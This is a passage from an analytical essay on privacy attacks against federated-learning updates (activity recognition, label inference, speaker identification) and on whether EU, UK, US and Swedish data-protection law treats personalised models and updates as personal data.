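Personalisation methods with a shared body and a private head already withhold some layers, so any privacy this provides requires no extra measures. Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021), in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, measured that privacy on recordings from phone motion sensors. They trained a network to recognise activities such as walking and jogging, using one dataset of 24 people and another of 58. Each client returned the two lower layers and kept the upper ones.

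The server tried to infer each person's gender and whether they were overweight. To make this easier, it sent everyone a model averaged only from women's models, or only from overweight people's, and looked at how each client's training changed it. When clients returned the whole model, the server got the gender right about 90% of the time in the smaller collection. Withholding the upper layers reduced the accuracy of the attacks by 10% to 20%, but they stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a test for whether someone had taken part in training fell to about chance in the smaller collection.

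Activity recognition improved slightly when clients withheld their upper layers. Adding noise to the updates instead of withholding layers reduced the leak by up to 12% and recognition accuracy by up to 10%. But Jourdan and colleagues tried only one noise level and gave no ε for it, so the comparison doesn't show that withholding layers generally works better than noise.

Which layers to withhold depends on the leak. The 2021 gender attack by Feng and colleagues and the footprint attack both worked best on the lowest layers, so a speech recogniser that withholds only its upper layers would give the server the most revealing part. A keyboard that withholds its output layer hides the biases that reveal typed words, but a server could still run text attacks that use the embeddings or attention layers.

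### Inferring labels without the private head

Keeping the model's head private may not hide the labels it was trained on. *Personalized Label Inference Attack in Federated Transfer Learning via Contrastive Meta Learning* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on FedRep, in which the client returns only the body. Because the body is trained through the private head, it gradually adapts to the client's labels.

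In one experiment, 20 clients trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The server had 500 labelled pictures, 150 of them from the target client. It ran these through the body it had sent out and the one it got back, recorded the output of every layer, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from these outputs. The classifier also learned to emphasise the differences between the two bodies. It predicted labels correctly 68% to 79% of the time, compared with 27% to 40% for two older attacks.

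The attacker needs the picture to predict its label, and anyone with a picture of a cat can already see that it shows a cat. The attack would matter more for data whose labels aren't visible, such as a scan with a diagnosis attached. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train the same classifier using only the body that the server had sent out, for comparison. An attacker with 500 labelled pictures and a good general-purpose body could classify many pictures without learning anything from the client, so the high score doesn't show how much of the information came from the client's update.

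The paper's noise test supports the same conclusion. When clients added noise, the recogniser's accuracy fell from 88% to 72%, and the attack's from 68% to 62%. We would expect this if much of the attack's success came from the server's own labelled pictures, which client noise doesn't affect. The paper's "epsilon" can't be the usual ε, because 0 stands for no noise, so the result doesn't show how the attack would fare against a given privacy guarantee.

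## Whether a personalised model is personal data

Companies that train models on people's phones have to decide whether data-protection law covers what the phones send back. A common argument that it doesn't has three steps:

1. Raw data, such as recordings and messages, never leave the device.
2. Only raw data are personal.
3. Therefore the device shares nothing personal.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues come close to this argument in their survey, where they write that updates don't reflect personal information about users. The argument is valid, but its premise that only raw data are personal is wrong in EU law. Keeping the raw data on the device therefore doesn't by itself settle whether the model is personal data.

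### What the law counts as personal

In ordinary federated learning, the recordings stay on the phone, although in Google's newer keyboard system phones upload encrypted training data to sealed hardware. But training on a recording is a use of personal data wherever it happens. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025) with Spain's regulator. According to the report, a provider still needs a legal basis for training on the device, and has to inform users and secure the data.

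Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any information about a person is personal data if someone could identify that person, directly or indirectly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, considered trained models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). According to the opinion, information can relate to someone even in a form that only a machine can read, and personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. The EDPB therefore rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and told regulators to judge each model separately.

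A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, both the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from the weights and the likelihood of obtaining it by querying the model are insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and what else the attacker knows.

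A personalised model cannot be considered anonymous if its purpose is to reproduce information about the person whose data trained it. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice. A personalised speech recogniser is meant to transcribe its user accurately, so a regulator would have to assess how much it reveals about them.

The personalised recogniser would probably do badly on the EDPB's criteria for whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB still uses older guidance, which tests whether someone could single out a person, link records about them or infer something new about them. The footprint attack links two models from the same speaker, and other attacks infer gender. The EDPB also suggests comparing the amount of training data with the number of weights. Each personalised TED model had about 14 million weights and was trained on about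 five minutes of speech, or 30,000 frames, so it had more than 450 weights per frame. Filtering a model's outputs wouldn't help against a federated server, which can read the weights directly.

The Opinion is about trained models, but the GDPR's definition of personal data can cover any kind of information, so calling something an update rather than a model doesn't exempt it.

The TechDispatch applies a similar test to updates. It advises companies not to assume that updates are anonymous, and to ask whether anyone could extract information about an individual from them. Its own answer mainly discusses whether an attacker could reconstruct the training data, which it considers impossible in most cases. This answer is too narrow, since an attacker can learn a user's accent without recovering any of their words. The TechDispatch does point out that local models reveal more than the combined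 one and need their own assessment. The document isn't a statement of EDPS policy.

If an update is personal data, the company may still collect it, but it needs a legal basis, and it has to tell users what it collects, protect the updates and respect users' rights over them. The global model may be anonymous even if the updates are not, because it averages over many thousands of people. According to the EDPB, the GDPR wouldn't apply to running a model that is really anonymous, even if the company had broken the law in training it. The company would still be liable for the training.

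### Personal for one observer but not for another

Replacing account names with codes is a common precaution. The Court of Justice of the EU considered the effect of this in September 2025, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*. After the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a random code instead of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

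According to the court's press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, coded data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". They may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on what that organisation knows. The case concerned the data-protection law for EU institutions, which courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

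The ruling fits federated learning well because the observers differ in what they hold and know. The last column below applies the court's reasoning to each of them, though no court has ruled on these cases.

| Who holds the data | What could identify the user | Personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| A server that stores updates under account names | The account | Yes |
| A server that replaces the names with codes but keeps the key | The key | Yes |
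| A server that deletes the names but keeps an older model from a known user | A footprint match | Possibly, depending on how reliable the match is |
| A stranger with an unnamed adapter and nothing else | Nothing obvious | Probably not |
| A stranger with an unnamed speech model and recordings of the person it came from | A match with a model fine-tuned on the recordings | Possibly |
| Anyone who has only the sum of thousands of updates | A rare word or name | Usually not |

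By the same reasoning, a phone company that passes coded updates to a contractor should tell its users that it does so, even if the contractor couldn't identify any of them.

The answer in the uncertain rows depends on how likely identification must be for a model to count as personal data. In the earlier example of a search through 10,000 clients, a flagged model had about a 1% chance of being the right one, a hundred times the chance for a random pick. The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" for a model to count as anonymous but gives no number, so a regulator could decide either way. The list of things that can make a person identifiable also includes "singling out", so an attacker who links a user's updates into one profile might hold personal data without learning a name.

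The EDPB's 2024 Opinion predates the ruling, and its test refers to means available to the company "or another person", which could be read as covering anyone. The Board has since moved towards the court's view in its 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes the draft's approach as specific to the recipient, so the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

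### Accents and illnesses

The GDPR forbids the use of special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. They include data about health, data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and biometric data used to identify someone. The EDPB left these categories out of its analysis of AI models.

Illness is the easier case, because a company that ran the dysarthria attack on a user's update and stored the result would hold health data about that user. A wrong result would make little difference, since the EDPB counts inaccurate inferences as personal data too. It also wouldn't matter whether the attack beat the baseline, because a guess about someone's illness from population statistics is still a claim about that person's health once the company records it.

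Accent isn't on the GDPR's list of special categories of data, but it may reveal a trait that is. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that the stricter rules for listed traits also cover information that reveals them indirectly. In that case, publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. An accent label such as "Arabic" or "Turkish" probably suggests ethnic origin strongly enough to count, while "Australian" probably doesn't. If a company used the footprint attack to identify speakers, it would be using biometric data.

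The law is less clear when nobody analyses the update. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, which held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban applies to the whole set. Nobody can separate the weights that carry information about an illness from the rest of an update, so on a strict reading the ban would cover every update from a user with a speech disorder.

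The same reading would cover every voice recording of that user, even an ordinary voicemail, so courts may not go that far. The company's purpose would probably matter, as would how easily someone could infer the trait. The company can avoid the problem by asking users for explicit consent and telling them what an update can reveal.

### The dropped EU redefinition, and rules elsewhere

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a test like the court's to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would be personal only for an organisation that could itself identify the person. A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission specify when coded data fall outside the law.

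Supporters of the new definition wanted someone other than the regulators to set these limits. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the body that enforces a law shouldn't be the only one to define its scope. Digital-rights campaigners opposed the definition, and EDRi welcomes its removal in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) as preserving a core safeguard.

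The member states removed both provisions. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reports that the new definition was already missing from a draft dated 20 February 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on 21 October to keep the existing definition and add wording about pseudonymised data. This is a negotiating position, and the Council still has to agree on a text with the European Parliament before it can become law.

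The dispute has limited importance for federated learning, because a server that knows whose update it holds would have personal data under either definition, and the court's ruling already protects recipients who can't identify anyone. The dropped Article 41a could have mattered more, because the Commission might have used it to exempt particular ways of coding updates.

Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) sets out the regulator's approach. Under this approach, companies should assess the risk from attackers who see gradients, a single client's update or changes in a model over time. If they find that updates may expose identifiable information, they should combine federated learning with other protections.

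The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with models through consumer protection law instead. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, along with the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC didn't have to decide whether a model is personal data, because it treated the models as the product of misused photos. The same approach would apply to a federated model whose developer had misled its users, regardless of what its weights revealed.

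Since 2025, California's privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. It's unclear whether that wording covers a personalised speech recogniser, which outputs only transcripts but whose weights reveal the user's accent.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Domingo-Ferrer argues that European regulators are too cautious about models in general. He points out that releasing a model isn't like releasing its training data, because someone has to attack the model to learn anything about that data, and most attacks work less well in practice than the literature suggests.

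In his argument about membership inference, an attacker wants to know whether a neighbour's record was in the training data. A match proves little unless the data cover the whole population, because the record might belong to someone else of the same age, job and postcode. Even with full coverage, the attacker learns the neighbour's income only if all the matching records show a similar income. Few training sets meet both conditions. He also cites a review of published attacks that found none both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model that was not overfitted.

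An attacker who reconstructs a plausible picture or sentence from a model normally can't check whether it was in the training data without already having that data. Differential privacy, one of the defences, can reduce a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more at settings that give meaningful protection. If the risk of reconstruction is small, companies lose that accuracy for little benefit.

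This argument is strong for a finished global model trained on many people, but much of it fails for a single user's update. The server often knows whose data it has, so it doesn't need to rule out other people of the same age and job. Varied records no longer offer protection either, because one person's recordings all share the same accent. Leakage also depends less on overfitting. Memorising particular sentences would make a speech recogniser worse, but a personalised one is meant to adapt to its user's voice, and an attacker can use that adaptation to identify the speaker.

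Reconstructed speech is still difficult to check, but an attacker can check recovered text against the gradient. Domingo-Ferrer accepts part of this. Besides his exception for phones whose data describe one owner, he notes that attacks that recover data from gradients are mainly a problem for federated learning, and that language models are far more vulnerable to membership inference on their fine-tuning data than on their original training data.

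### Attacks seen and attacks possible

A sceptic can also point out that the evidence comes from laboratories. Researchers tested all the attacks described so far on public data sets, simulated clients or volunteers, and none of the studies documents an attacker using a client's update against a real user.

The closest real case involves two Swedish healthcare providers that used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider trained might contain sensitive information that the other could potentially reconstruct, though it acknowledged that such attacks are difficult. The project ended without an extension, although nobody had attacked it.

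The concern was reasonable, because with only two participants, each can usually calculate the other's exact update. That doesn't establish that anyone could have rebuilt patients' records from the update, and the study treats the case as an example of the harm that uncertainty about the risk can cause. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the parties assess the specific risks.

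The lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety. Users can't tell whether a server is analysing its copies of their updates, and someone denied a job or insurance wouldn't know if an update was the reason. The server can also keep the copies until a better attack exists.

Attacks have improved before. A trained network recognised speakers from weights that had seemed almost useless, and a new search method made a text attack work again after noise had stopped it. A company that had tested only the earlier attacks would have wrongly concluded that its updates were safe. For claims of anonymity, the EDPB likewise treats passing tests against known attacks as evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

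A safeguard should therefore be judged by what a capable observer could do with the data, rather than by the attacks someone has already carried out. The legal test limits this standard to means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use, which answers the sceptics' best objection, that the standard has no limit because nobody can rule out every future attack. Rebuilding a short utterance took a few hours on one graphics processor in 2021, which is within reach of any company that runs a server. An attack that needs 1,300 labelled personalised models is harder for a stranger, but the server operator could produce those models itself from public recordings.

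A company also doesn't have to test every possible attack, because differential privacy with enough noise added on the device limits even attacks that nobody has invented yet. But an update with that much noise can't contain a model that closely fits its user, so a company that wants personalised models on its server will generally have to treat them as personal data.
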